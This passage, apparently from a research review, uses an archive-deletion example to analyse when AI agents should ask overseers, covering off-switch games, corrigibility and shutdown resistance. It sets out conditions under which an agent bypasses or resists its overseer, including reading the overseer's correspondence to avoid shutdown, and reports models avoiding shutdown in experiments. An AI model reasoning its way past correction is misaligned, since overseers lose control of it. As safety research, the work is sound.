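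The agent can also learn from sources that demand less of the overseer than a direct question. The archive reviews happen anyway, so using their evidence adds no burden. An agent that reviews until an exception appears or 25 batches pass without one has an expected loss of 0.57 from the final deletion, which is 0.43 less than the burden of asking at the outset. But this takes about 19 reviews on average, so if the overseer held them only to avoid one question, the plan would be worthwhile only if the burden of each review were less than about 0.023. Asking one question on the first day would usually be easier on the overseer.

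*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) proves that the best policy for an agent that can search for the answer itself is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask a human. In the paper's worked example, the agent asks at once if submitting a question costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, after three if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. The agent can't recover the cost of a submitted question, but it may keep searching while it waits for the human.

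### What miscalibration costs

All these calculations use the agent's own credence, so an error in the credence can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.98 when the evidence warrants only 0.85. Its credence is over the threshold, so it deletes without asking. The expected loss is 0.15 × 20 = 3, compared with a loss of 1 for asking. If its credence is instead 0.85 when the evidence warrants 0.98, it asks, and accepts a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4.

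The overconfident agent wastes 2 and the underconfident one wastes 0.6, so in this example one overconfident deletion does as much damage as about three needless questions. The gap is larger in the worst cases, because a needless question can waste at most 1, the full loss from asking, while an overconfident deletion can lose up to 19 more than asking would have.

Miscalibration doesn't affect the decision when the stated and warranted credences fall on the same side of the threshold. An agent that states 0.7 when 0.9 is warranted would ask at either credence. With a backup, the overconfident agent in the first example would have been right to act, because its stated credence of 0.98 and the warranted 0.85 are both well above one half. A calibration score that averages over all claims doesn't reflect this, so an overseer should look most closely at claims with credences near the threshold.

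The most damaging error in the archive example comes from overestimating how reliably reviews reveal exceptions. If people skim the lists and a batch reveals an exception only 1% of the time, the agent's confidence after thirty quiet batches should be 0.67 instead of 0.97, and deleting everything has an expected loss of 6.6. The agent that allowed for skimming reported 0.79, so it would ask.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies the same trade-off in question answering, where a language model can answer from memory or search first. A correct answer scores 1 if the model gives it immediately and a smaller amount, γ, if it searches first. The model should therefore search when γ times its chance of being right afterwards exceeds its chance of being right now. If γ is 0.8 and the search always finds the answer, the model should answer from memory only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.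 A model that overrates its memory will skip searches it needs, so the method gives it calibrated estimates before it chooses.

### Hedged action and its limits

The agent can also hedge by moving the legal, payroll and press files to a separate folder and deleting the rest. If the extra storage costs 0.5, hedging is better than asking at any credence. Until *p* reaches 0.975, which takes 31 quiet batches, it is also better than deleting everything. The hedge protects the overseer only if the three groups cover every file the overseer might want.

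Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed a method of hedging for robots whose designers forget things. A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, and the robot later meets others. The robot therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in the light of the environment it was written for:

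P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned by following the written one in training)

The parameter β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Combined with a prior, this gives the robot a posterior over true rewards. If two true rewards would have favoured the same behaviour in the training environment, the robot should remain uncertain between them.

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass and target cells. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and trains it on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also contains 5% lava, which the designer never thought about. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through the lava. If it also considers that the training map had no lava, it can infer that the designer would have written the same reward whether they hated lava or loved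 it.

That knowledge isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a lava cell being worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take a short cut through the lava. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, planning for the expected reward is the same as planning with the average reward function, which discards the uncertainty. Their robot instead draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior and chooses the route whose worst score across the sample is highest, which takes it round the lava.

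The cautious robot handles conflicting evidence in a similar way. In one version, two sensors agree about every cell in training but disagree about some cells in the test, and the robot heads for a target that both sensors identify. It also entered lava less often than the literal robot when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements per cell. It did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that had already labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target.

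Worst-case planning and the expected-loss rule that sets the 0.95 threshold differ mainly in where the caution comes from. Under the archive's figures, a mistake is twenty times as bad as a question, so an agent that minimises expected loss is already careful. The Lavaland robot treats unfamiliar terrain as no more likely to be bad than good, so its caution comes from planning for the worst case. If it thought the terrain was equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or +10, the average would be −30, and ordinary expected-reward planning would avoid the lava too.

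Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would steer clear of "a giant pot of gold". In the archive, a worst-case agent holds a file back if any hypothesis on its list, however improbable, makes that file precious. The longer the list, the less it deletes, and once every file is precious under some hypothesis, it deletes nothing. More quiet reviews don't change this, because they make an exception less likely without ruling it out.

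Sampling hypotheses softens this, but somewhat arbitrarily. An exception with a credence of 0.03 has a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of ten hypotheses and a 95% chance in a sample of a hundred. The agent's caution then depends on how many hypotheses its programmers had the compute to sample.

When a worst-case agent is very unsure, its behavior depends on which outcome its designers score as zero. Rewards are relative, so each hypothesis needs a reference point before the agent can compare worst cases. If doing nothing scores zero under every hypothesis, the agent acts only when acting beats doing nothing under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with its starting position as the reference point will tend to stay put when its reward estimates vary widely. Staying put is usually safe for a robot surrounded by lava, but an agent that leaves every file in place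 does not help an overseer who will run out of storage on Friday.

The later paper *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) leaves the choice of rule open and lists several options, including taking the worst case for each state or for a whole route, and comparing rewards with a baseline. Taking the worst case state by state is more cautious, because the agent can assume a different worst hypothesis for each state. An archive agent that did this would protect a legal file in case legal files are the exception and a payroll file in case payroll files are, even if it knew that the overseer had only one exception. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the state-by-state rule more robust in their tests, probably because their sample of hypotheses was small. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to fixing badly specified rewards.

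### Trading mistakes against "I don't know"

An agent that asks about every doubtful file can also ask far too many questions. Suppose it goes through the archive one file at a time. For each file it predicts "delete", predicts "keep" or says "I don't know", and the overseer then gives the right answer. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, introduced the KWIK framework, in which the learner may say "I don't know" but must never make a wrong prediction.

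A simple KWIK learner keeps a list of every policy the overseer might have. If all the policies give the same answer for a file, it predicts that answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer and removes the policies that were wrong. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one policy, so a learner that starts with N policies outputs it at most N − 1 times.

If the overseer wants to keep exactly one file out of 1,024 and the agent doesn't know which, a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" 1,023 times. A learner that always predicts "delete" makes one mistake and then knows the answer. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, use an example of this form to argue for letting the learner make a few mistakes. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) likewise calls the demand for absolute certainty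 too strong. Asking the overseer which file to keep would be better than either, but in this framework the learner hears about only one file at a time.

Sayedi and colleagues prove that a learner with *N* possible policies to choose from, allowed *k* mistakes, needs to say "I don't know" at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) times. With 100 possible policies and one mistake allowed, the limit is 20.

1. For each file, the learner counts how many of the remaining policies would keep it and how many would delete it.
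2. If the smaller group has at least 10 policies, the learner says "I don't know". Whatever the answer, at least 10 policies drop out, so this can happen at most 10 times.
3. If the smaller group has fewer than 10 policies, the learner goes with the larger group. If that prediction is wrong, only the smaller group survives, so fewer than 10 policies are left.
4. After its one mistake, the learner switches to the strict KWIK method, which needs fewer than 10 further don't-knows.

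The total is at most 20, compared with 99 for a learner that may never be wrong. Adjusting the cutoff along the way reduces the total to about 14. Sayedi and colleagues link the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With two eggs and 100 floors, finding that floor also takes at most 14 drops, because you can skip floors with the first egg but must go up one floor at a time with the second.

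Whether it is worth allowing a mistake depends on how large the penalty for a mistake is compared with the penalty for saying "I don't know". The table gives the maximum total penalty for each policy with 100 hypotheses, if each "I don't know" has a penalty of 1. The learner in the last row always goes with the majority of the remaining hypotheses, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

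| Mistakes allowed | Most don't-knows | Cost if a mistake costs 2 | Cost if a mistake costs 20 | Cost if a mistake costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 40 | 120 |
| 2 | 13 | 17 | 53 | 213 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 120 | 600 |

The best of these guarantees comes from never asking when a mistake costs 2, from allowing one mistake when it costs 20, and from allowing none when it costs 100. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the special case where mistakes have infinite cost and abstaining has finite cost. The act-or-ask rule has the same limit. If a question costs 1 and a mistake costs L, the confidence threshold for acting is 1 − 1/L, which approaches certainty as L grows.

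Like Kelly's bounds on retractions, these guarantees need no prior, because they hold even when an adversary chooses both the files and the right policy. They count wrong predictions rather than retractions, which is closer to what the overseer cares about. But they assume that the learner is told the right answer after every prediction and can use it. The small batches meet that assumption but the final deletion doesn't, so any mistakes the learner is allowed should be in the batches.

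Sayedi and colleagues also give a faster method for rules of a particular form, and it suits the archive. Suppose each file has tags, and the overseer wants to keep any file with at least one protected tag, but the agent doesn't know which tags are protected. The agent sorts tags into protected, unprotected and undecided. It keeps any file with a protected tag and deletes any file whose tags are all unprotected. Otherwise, if the file has one undecided tag, the agent asks, and the answer settles that tag. If the file has two or more, the agent keeps it without asking. When that turns out to be a mistake, all the undecided tags must be unprotected, so the agent settles at least two at once.

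With ten tags, the agent's questions and mistakes together never exceed ten. The mistakes are all harmless, since the agent sometimes keeps a file it could have deleted but never deletes one it should have kept. It hedges and still learns from the result, whereas a worst-case planner with no feedback would go on keeping the same files.

### REVOIR: pricing a question before asking it

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turn the value of information into a procedure for language-model agents, which they call REVOIR. In its question-answering version, the agent does the following at each turn:

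1. It proposes five possible intents, scores each from 0 to 10 against the conversation, and rescales the scores to add up to one.
2. It drafts five questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user with each intent would give, updates its belief, and estimates how good its reply would then be. The value of asking is the average result minus the cost of the question and the answer.
3. It drafts a reply and estimates how well that would serve a user with each intent. If the user can correct the reply, it adds the expected value of a second attempt after the correction, minus the cost of the correction.
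4. It asks if the best question has a higher value than acting now, and otherwise acts.

In question answering, the cost of a message is zero up to a word limit that the user sets, then rises to 1 at twice that limit. The agent estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the weight of its leading hypothesis.

The third step separates the archive's small batches from the final deletion. Suppose that restoring a wrongly deleted batch and explaining the problem costs the overseer 1.5. At a credence of 0.6, acting has an expected cost of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, which is less than the cost of asking. The agent also learns from the correction what it would have learned by asking. A correction after the final deletion would come too late, so acting has an expected cost of 8 and the agent should ask first.

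Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove that when asking carries no penalty, an agent that adapts to the answer does no worse on average than if it hadn't asked. A Bayesian agent's expected credence after the reply equals its current credence, so if it kept its current plan whatever the user said, it would do as well on average as without asking. Because it can switch when a reply favours a different plan, it does at least that well and sometimes better.

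In many earlier methods, the agent asks whichever question would most reduce its uncertainty and continues until it is confident enough. This is a special case of REVOIR in which the only reward is certainty. An archive agent of this type might keep asking which year's payroll files the overseer needs even though the agent already plans to retain them all.

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the answer depends on whether the user means the 1947 film or a remake. One language model simulated the user, and another graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. "Clarifications" include both questions and corrections. ReAct is a standard method in which the model reasons in words before each step, without explicitly calculating value.

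| Method | Questions, no corrections possible | Score | Clarifications, corrections possible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, largest word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Most informative question, largest word limit | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Ask until confident enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

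The differences in score are small, and ReAct is slightly ahead when the user can correct the answer. A vote among 20 ReAct attempts scored 0.564 without corrections, higher than REVOIR, but used more than three times as much text. REVOIR has a clearer advantage in needing less from the user, and it was the only method that used fewer clarifications when corrections became possible.

With GPT-5.4-mini, a newer small model, ReAct asked very few clarifying questions and its answers suffered. When reasoning effort was set above "low", the model still requested very few clarifications, and its scores rose only slightly and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to check whether it had understood the question. They found similar trends in two other small models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

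Hedging also worked well for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the grader didn't penalise length. With more than minimal reasoning, the model scored higher by answering at once than with any of the interactive methods. Its answers were long and covered several readings of the question. For example, its reply about Santa listed the actors from four versions. A user might penalise that length, and an agent can't hedge this way when it must choose a single action, such as whether to delete a file.

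The second test, ADAPT, has an agent prepare meals in a simulated household with more than 230 objects, for users with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of those preferences that the result satisfies. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR scored 58.8% for users among those examples and 56.0% for new ones. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions scored 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR scored 51.5% and 49.5%, about the same as an agent that always asks, but it asked only an eleventh as many questions.

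REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only as preparation for another. For example, the answer to "Is the company in any lawsuits?" may not change the deletion list until the agent also asks which files the lawsuit concerns. Both tests used simulated users, though in a small check human judges agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether an answer was satisfactory. REVOIR also still performed well when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess."

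### Training a model to ask better questions

REVOIR does its calculations while the user waits. M R and colleagues instead trained a model in advance to ask questions worth answering, using image generation as the task. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote what remained as an ordinary request. The model, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), could question a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of missing details it included in its final description.

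When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so training had improved its questions without making it better at guessing.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people. Each person did three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one, for a total of 456 rounds. In each round, the participant looked at a target image, wrote a request for it, and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they liked.

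| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Words of dialogue | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Improvement in the description's similarity to the reference text | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Improvement in the image's similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Tokens generated by the model | 5,563 | 2,698 |

People answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got closer to the target. The similarity scores come from a model that compares the meaning of texts and images, and the gains are small in absolute terms but statistically reliable. After statistical adjustment, each question was about 21 words longer and drew an answer about 17 words longer, so counting questions alone overstates how much work people were spared. The study didn't measure how much mental effort participants felt they had spent.

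The task was easier than most delegation in one respect, because participants had exactly what they wanted in view throughout. An overseer clearing an archive may not remember the payroll files until someone mentions them. M R and colleagues list this difference among the study's limitations, along with its use of a single task and a single assistant model.

The study also didn't test whether the assistant stops asking at the right time, because it asked a question at every turn and the participant decided when they had answered enough. In the simulations, trained models that could choose when to stop asked fewer questions than there were missing details, and they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question for each detail. M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience, expecting that it might learn to ask its most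 valuable questions first. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones.

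## How confidence about intent affects accepting correction

An agent that follows the act-or-ask rule decides for itself when to involve the overseer, so overseers also need to be able to stop it when it hasn't asked. If the agent is sure it knows what they want, it may see no reason to let them.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent deciding whether to let an overseer correct it. The agent has an action in mind. It can act at once and bypass the overseer, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the overseer to allow it or switch the agent off. The action is worth U to the overseer, and switching off is worth zero. The overseer knows U, but the agent has only a belief about it.

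If the agent doesn't wait, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U], the average value of acting, and zero. If it waits, and the overseer allows the action exactly when U is positive, it can expect E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting therefore gains

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The agent's expected gain from letting the overseer decide is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. This gain is the value of information when asking the overseer has no downside.

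Suppose a deletion is worth +1 if the overseer wants it and −2 if not. If the AI is 70% confident that the overseer wants it, acting has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Waiting for the overseer has an expected value of 0.7, a gain of 0.6, because the overseer stops every unwanted deletion. At 99% confidence, acting has an expected value of 0.97 and waiting 0.99, so waiting gains only 0.02.

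The agent gains from waiting for the overseer's decision only if that decision is linked to U. An agent that saw the pressing of the off switch as a random event would never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and stopping.

### When the overseer can be wrong

A small amount of human error is enough to erase a gain of 0.02. In the last column of the table, the overseer decides wrongly 5% of the time.

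| Credence that the overseer wants the deletion | Acting | Waiting, if the overseer never errs | Waiting, if the overseer errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With this overseer, waiting is better only up to a credence of about 0.974. Above that, an agent that cares only about the overseer's good will bypass the overseer, almost entirely because the overseer would stop some good deletions by mistake. At a credence of 0.99, those mistakes lose 0.05 on average, while wrongly approving bad deletions loses only 0.001.

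If the system's 0.99 confidence about what the overseer wants is warranted, bypassing the overseer gains 0.03. If the evidence warrants only 0.85 confidence, acting is worth 0.55 and waiting is worth 0.79, so bypassing the overseer loses 0.24, about eight times the gain in the first case.

In the archive, a wrong deletion is far worse, so the agent defers for longer. Suppose a correct final deletion is worth 1, a wrong one loses 20, and the overseer still errs 5% of the time. The agent should propose the deletion and wait for approval until its credence passes 0.997, which takes 53 quiet batches. But if people had been skimming the lists, so that each batch had only a 0.01 chance of revealing an exception, the warranted credence after 53 quiet batches would be 0.72. Deleting without approval would then lose almost 5 on average, while waiting would be worth about 0.4, provided the overseer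 read the final proposal more carefully than the batches.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't have the last word. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also give a formula for the case where the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × R − |μ| × P(correction)

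R is the average rate at which the overseer becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, so it measures how well the overseer's decisions track what matters. P(correction) is the probability that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. As the agent learns, σ² shrinks and the first term goes to zero, but the second remains if the overseer sometimes errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to beliefs and human errors of any form, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that when the human is fallible, only an uncertain robot will leave its off switch working.

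When an assistant is confident about what someone wants, even a small chance that the person will answer wrongly can make it better not to ask. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant is considering booking a hotel for Alice. It considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely, so it is 90% confident that Alice would want the booking. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if she is infallible. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants, perhaps because of a bad connection or self-deception, the assistant does better to book without asking.

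Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, but it would book the hotel regardless of her answer. The appeal of the off-switch game was that designers wouldn't have to specify the agent's values correctly, because the agent would defer. Neth objects that designers must instead get the agent's prior right, which is probably just as hard.

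### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

An agent can have a reason to bypass even an overseer who never errs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that also involves deleting files. The overseer knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

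| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the overseer should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 7/4 if the agent waits only when it has new code, which can crash the computer, and runs old code without waiting, since the worst result is then a harmless failure.

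The agent can fix this by telling the overseer which code it has. The overseer can then approve only the two matching combinations, which is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can communicate everything it has observed can always leave the decision to a rational overseer. But only limited communication, a better-informed overseer or a less-informed agent can each make the best policy less deferential.

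### Obedience and inferred preference

The off-switch game has one decision, but an agent usually receives many orders and learns from them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and takes the action that best satisfies them. If the inferring robot has the right model, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one at every step, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. It also obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best.

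A robot with the wrong model of human preferences may obey too much or too little. In simulations where preferences depended on ten features of each action, robots that also tracked irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the true model, but still outperformed a robot that always followed orders. Robots that missed relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than the always-obedient robot.

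A robot that infers what its overseer wants never carries out an order unless at least one hypothesis it is considering makes that order the best choice. If the archive agent has considered only legal, payroll and press files, it can't explain an instruction to keep the staff photographs, so it will probably treat the instruction as a mistake. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few. A richer model of the overseer's behaviour would also help. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who choose badly at first and improve with practice. They prove that a predictor can recover such a person's preferences in some settings, but that no guarantee is possible in others.

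A robot can act on a single hypothesis about what a person wants without becoming harder to correct. One version of Milli and colleagues' robot ignores its prior and acts on the hypothesis that best fits the person's orders. It obeys the first order whenever the ordered action is best under some hypothesis. A fully Bayesian robot may disobey that order because its prior can outweigh a single order.

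Milli and colleagues use this property to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often it would have obeyed each one if it had come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that the test fails if the robot misperceives its own actions. For example, an archive agent that can't tell moving a file from deleting it could perfectly predict its overseer's orders to move files, pass the test, and then delete the files.

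### Fully updated deference

Even with a good model, the agent's reason to defer is temporary, because learning removes the uncertainty behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has raised this objection, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, and Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it for general readers.

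Suppose the agent clearing the archive is sure that there is exactly one exception, considers legal, payroll and press equally likely, and has begun deleting when the overseer reaches for the off switch. If it guesses, it has a one in three chance of scoring 1. If it lets the overseer switch it off, the overseer will finish by hand, more slowly but with the right exception, for a score of perhaps 0.8. Allowing the shutdown is much better than guessing. But the agent could also resist, read the overseer's correspondence until it knows the right exception, and then finish the job for a score of 1. Expecting to learn the answer is enough reason for it to resist now, even though it doesn't know the answer yet.

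The agent's resistance to correction turns out well for the overseer if the exception the overseer wants is on the agent's list of possible exceptions. But if the overseer wants the contracts kept, which isn't on the list, the agent will study the correspondence, settle on the wrong exception and resist just as firmly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related limitation of their model, which treats the overseer's decision as the agent's only source of information. If the agent had other sources, they wrote, it might disable the off switch, learn what it needed and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an agent's deference depends on its other sources of information as well as its calibration.

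Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, replied to Yudkowsky in the Astral Codex Ten post that an agent that starts with a weak prior and gradually converges would become certain of something terrible only if its prior had ruled out the truth. He added that continuing to observe is also an action, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the agent should propose it and wait, as it would with any other action. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain, and that the agent can foresee this. He thought any rule for learning values that anyone can now write down would end up far from what people want. Russell thought a slightly wrong estimate would still serve people better than their own unaided efforts.

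According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's reply works if the agent's prior gives the truth some probability, but overseers want an off switch mainly for the cases where it doesn't.

Carey works out one such case. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the overseer knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the agent read the −50 as +54. An agent with the error takes the risky action whatever the overseer orders, because it looks better than the safe one either way. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, no strategy by the overseer can make the average positive.

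Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. This agent treats the command as evidence about which of the two values is correct, but carrying on is better under both, so it would ignore the command even if its credences were perfectly calibrated.

Hard-coding obedience to the command does help. The overseer can order the safe action and shut down any agent that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. This fails again if the agent can find a way to avoid receiving the command. Carey also considers giving an agent that shuts down exactly the reward it would otherwise expect. That works if avoiding the command would leave the agent slightly worse off, but not if it would leave the agent slightly better off.

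### Keeping the agent uncertain on purpose

Designers could try to keep the agent from becoming too sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated agents that were less certain than their evidence warranted. These agents had a stronger incentive to defer, but past a certain point the extra uncertainty made them less useful, especially when they had many actions to choose from. An agent was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule prescribed.

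In the example with a 5% error rate, an agent with a warranted credence of 0.99 that behaved as if it were at 0.97 would wait, and would lose 0.03 on average. That loss may be reasonable if the designers suspect that the agent's confidence is inflated. Suppose they think there is an 11% chance that the right figure is 0.85. The average credence is then about 0.974, the point where waiting becomes worthwhile anyway. Good calibration therefore already includes any doubt the designers can justify, and adding more makes the agent more correctable only by making it less useful.

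### Deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty

Another approach is to make deference a goal in its own right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent that scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. Separate scores reward keeping its off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, and usefulness has the lowest weight. The weights are far enough apart that no gain in usefulness can make up for a failure to defer. If a task's value can range from −20 to 20, for example, deference must have more than 20 times the weight of usefulness.

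In the one-round game, Nayebi's agent always waits, however confident it is and however unreliable the overseer. It therefore forgoes the 0.03 that a rightly confident agent would gain by acting. Nayebi also proves that an agent can accept every correction and still do harm on average, and guarantees a benefit only if the overseer reliably stops actions they expect to be worse than shutting down.

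Other recent proposals also avoid relying on doubt. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to alter any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept updates, even if the agent isn't already trying to serve human wishes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) retains uncertainty but requires the agent's preferences about outcomes to be independent of its preferences about shutdown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use a limited supply of oversight, without trying to infer what the human wants.

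In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical fixes for the shutdown problem can greatly reduce an agent's performance, and that designers need better evidence of resistance to judge whether the fixes are worthwhile. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that continuing would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% or less in the two OpenAI models but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. In another test, telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Some of the resistance therefore probably came from misreading what the overseer wanted most, which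 a clearer instruction can fix.

### What a stalwart agent does with a correction

A stalwart agent keeps its conjecture only while it remains the uniquely simplest one that fits the evidence. If the overseer never objects by mistake, the agent must therefore drop "delete them all" at the first objection, even after a thousand batches without one. A Bayesian agent that rules out mistaken objections must do the same.

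If overseers can err, a confident Bayesian agent may treat an objection as a mistake. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.99 that the overseer wants a deletion, which is worth +1 if wanted and −2 if not, and the overseer decides wrongly 5% of the time. One objection lowers the agent's credence to 0.84, and the deletion still looks worthwhile. A second, independent objection lowers it to about 0.21, and the agent stops. If a wrong deletion lost 20 instead of 2, one objection would be enough to stop it.

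Stalwartness provides no such calculation. If the agent allows for mistakes, no finite number of objections strictly refutes "delete them all". An agent that converges must eventually give in to persistent objections, but stalwartness doesn't limit how many it can ignore first.

The overseer can prevent this with a rule that every objection stands until they withdraw it. If the overseer eventually withdraws every mistaken objection, a withdrawal becomes one more effect that the agent might discover. By Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's measure, "the objection was a mistake" is then one step more complex than "the objection was genuine". An Ockham agent that gives an answer will therefore accept the correction until the overseer withdraws the objection.

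An order to stop, unlike an objection to deleting a particular file, is compatible with "delete them all", since the overseer may only want the server free for an hour. A stalwart agent can keep its conjecture and still halt the deletion, because stalwartness governs the answer it gives, not what it does. An agent that has committed to "delete them all" is more likely to treat the order as a mistake and carry on.

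## When the evidence cannot settle what the overseer wants

The long-run guarantees for Ockham methods and Bayesian agents depend on the same three assumptions: that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers, that the evidence will eventually separate it from the others, and that the overseer's wishes stay the same while the agent learns. The archive example satisfies all three by construction, but any of them can fail with a real overseer.

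### Wishes and mistakes can look alike

Suppose the overseer has approved thirty batches without comment. They may have read every list and want everything deleted, or they may want the payroll files kept but be approving every list unread. Both explanations predict the same approvals, now and in future, but the final deletion is right under the first and a disaster under the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. An observer sees only the behaviour, or *policy*, π, and a pair (p, R) fits it if p(R) = π. To isolate the difficulty, they suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict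 what the person would do in any situation, including how the person would answer any question.

Even this agent can't rule out any reward function. One possible planner produces π whatever reward function it receives, so it fits π when paired with any R. Familiar kinds of ambiguity about rewards are milder. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what the person prefers. Watching an efficient person in many environments can remove much of the remaining doubt, but if the person makes systematic mistakes, it may not help however many environments the agent sees.

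The agent also cannot solve this problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with an earlier theorem about *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable result. Whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

### Can simplicity identify the true pair?

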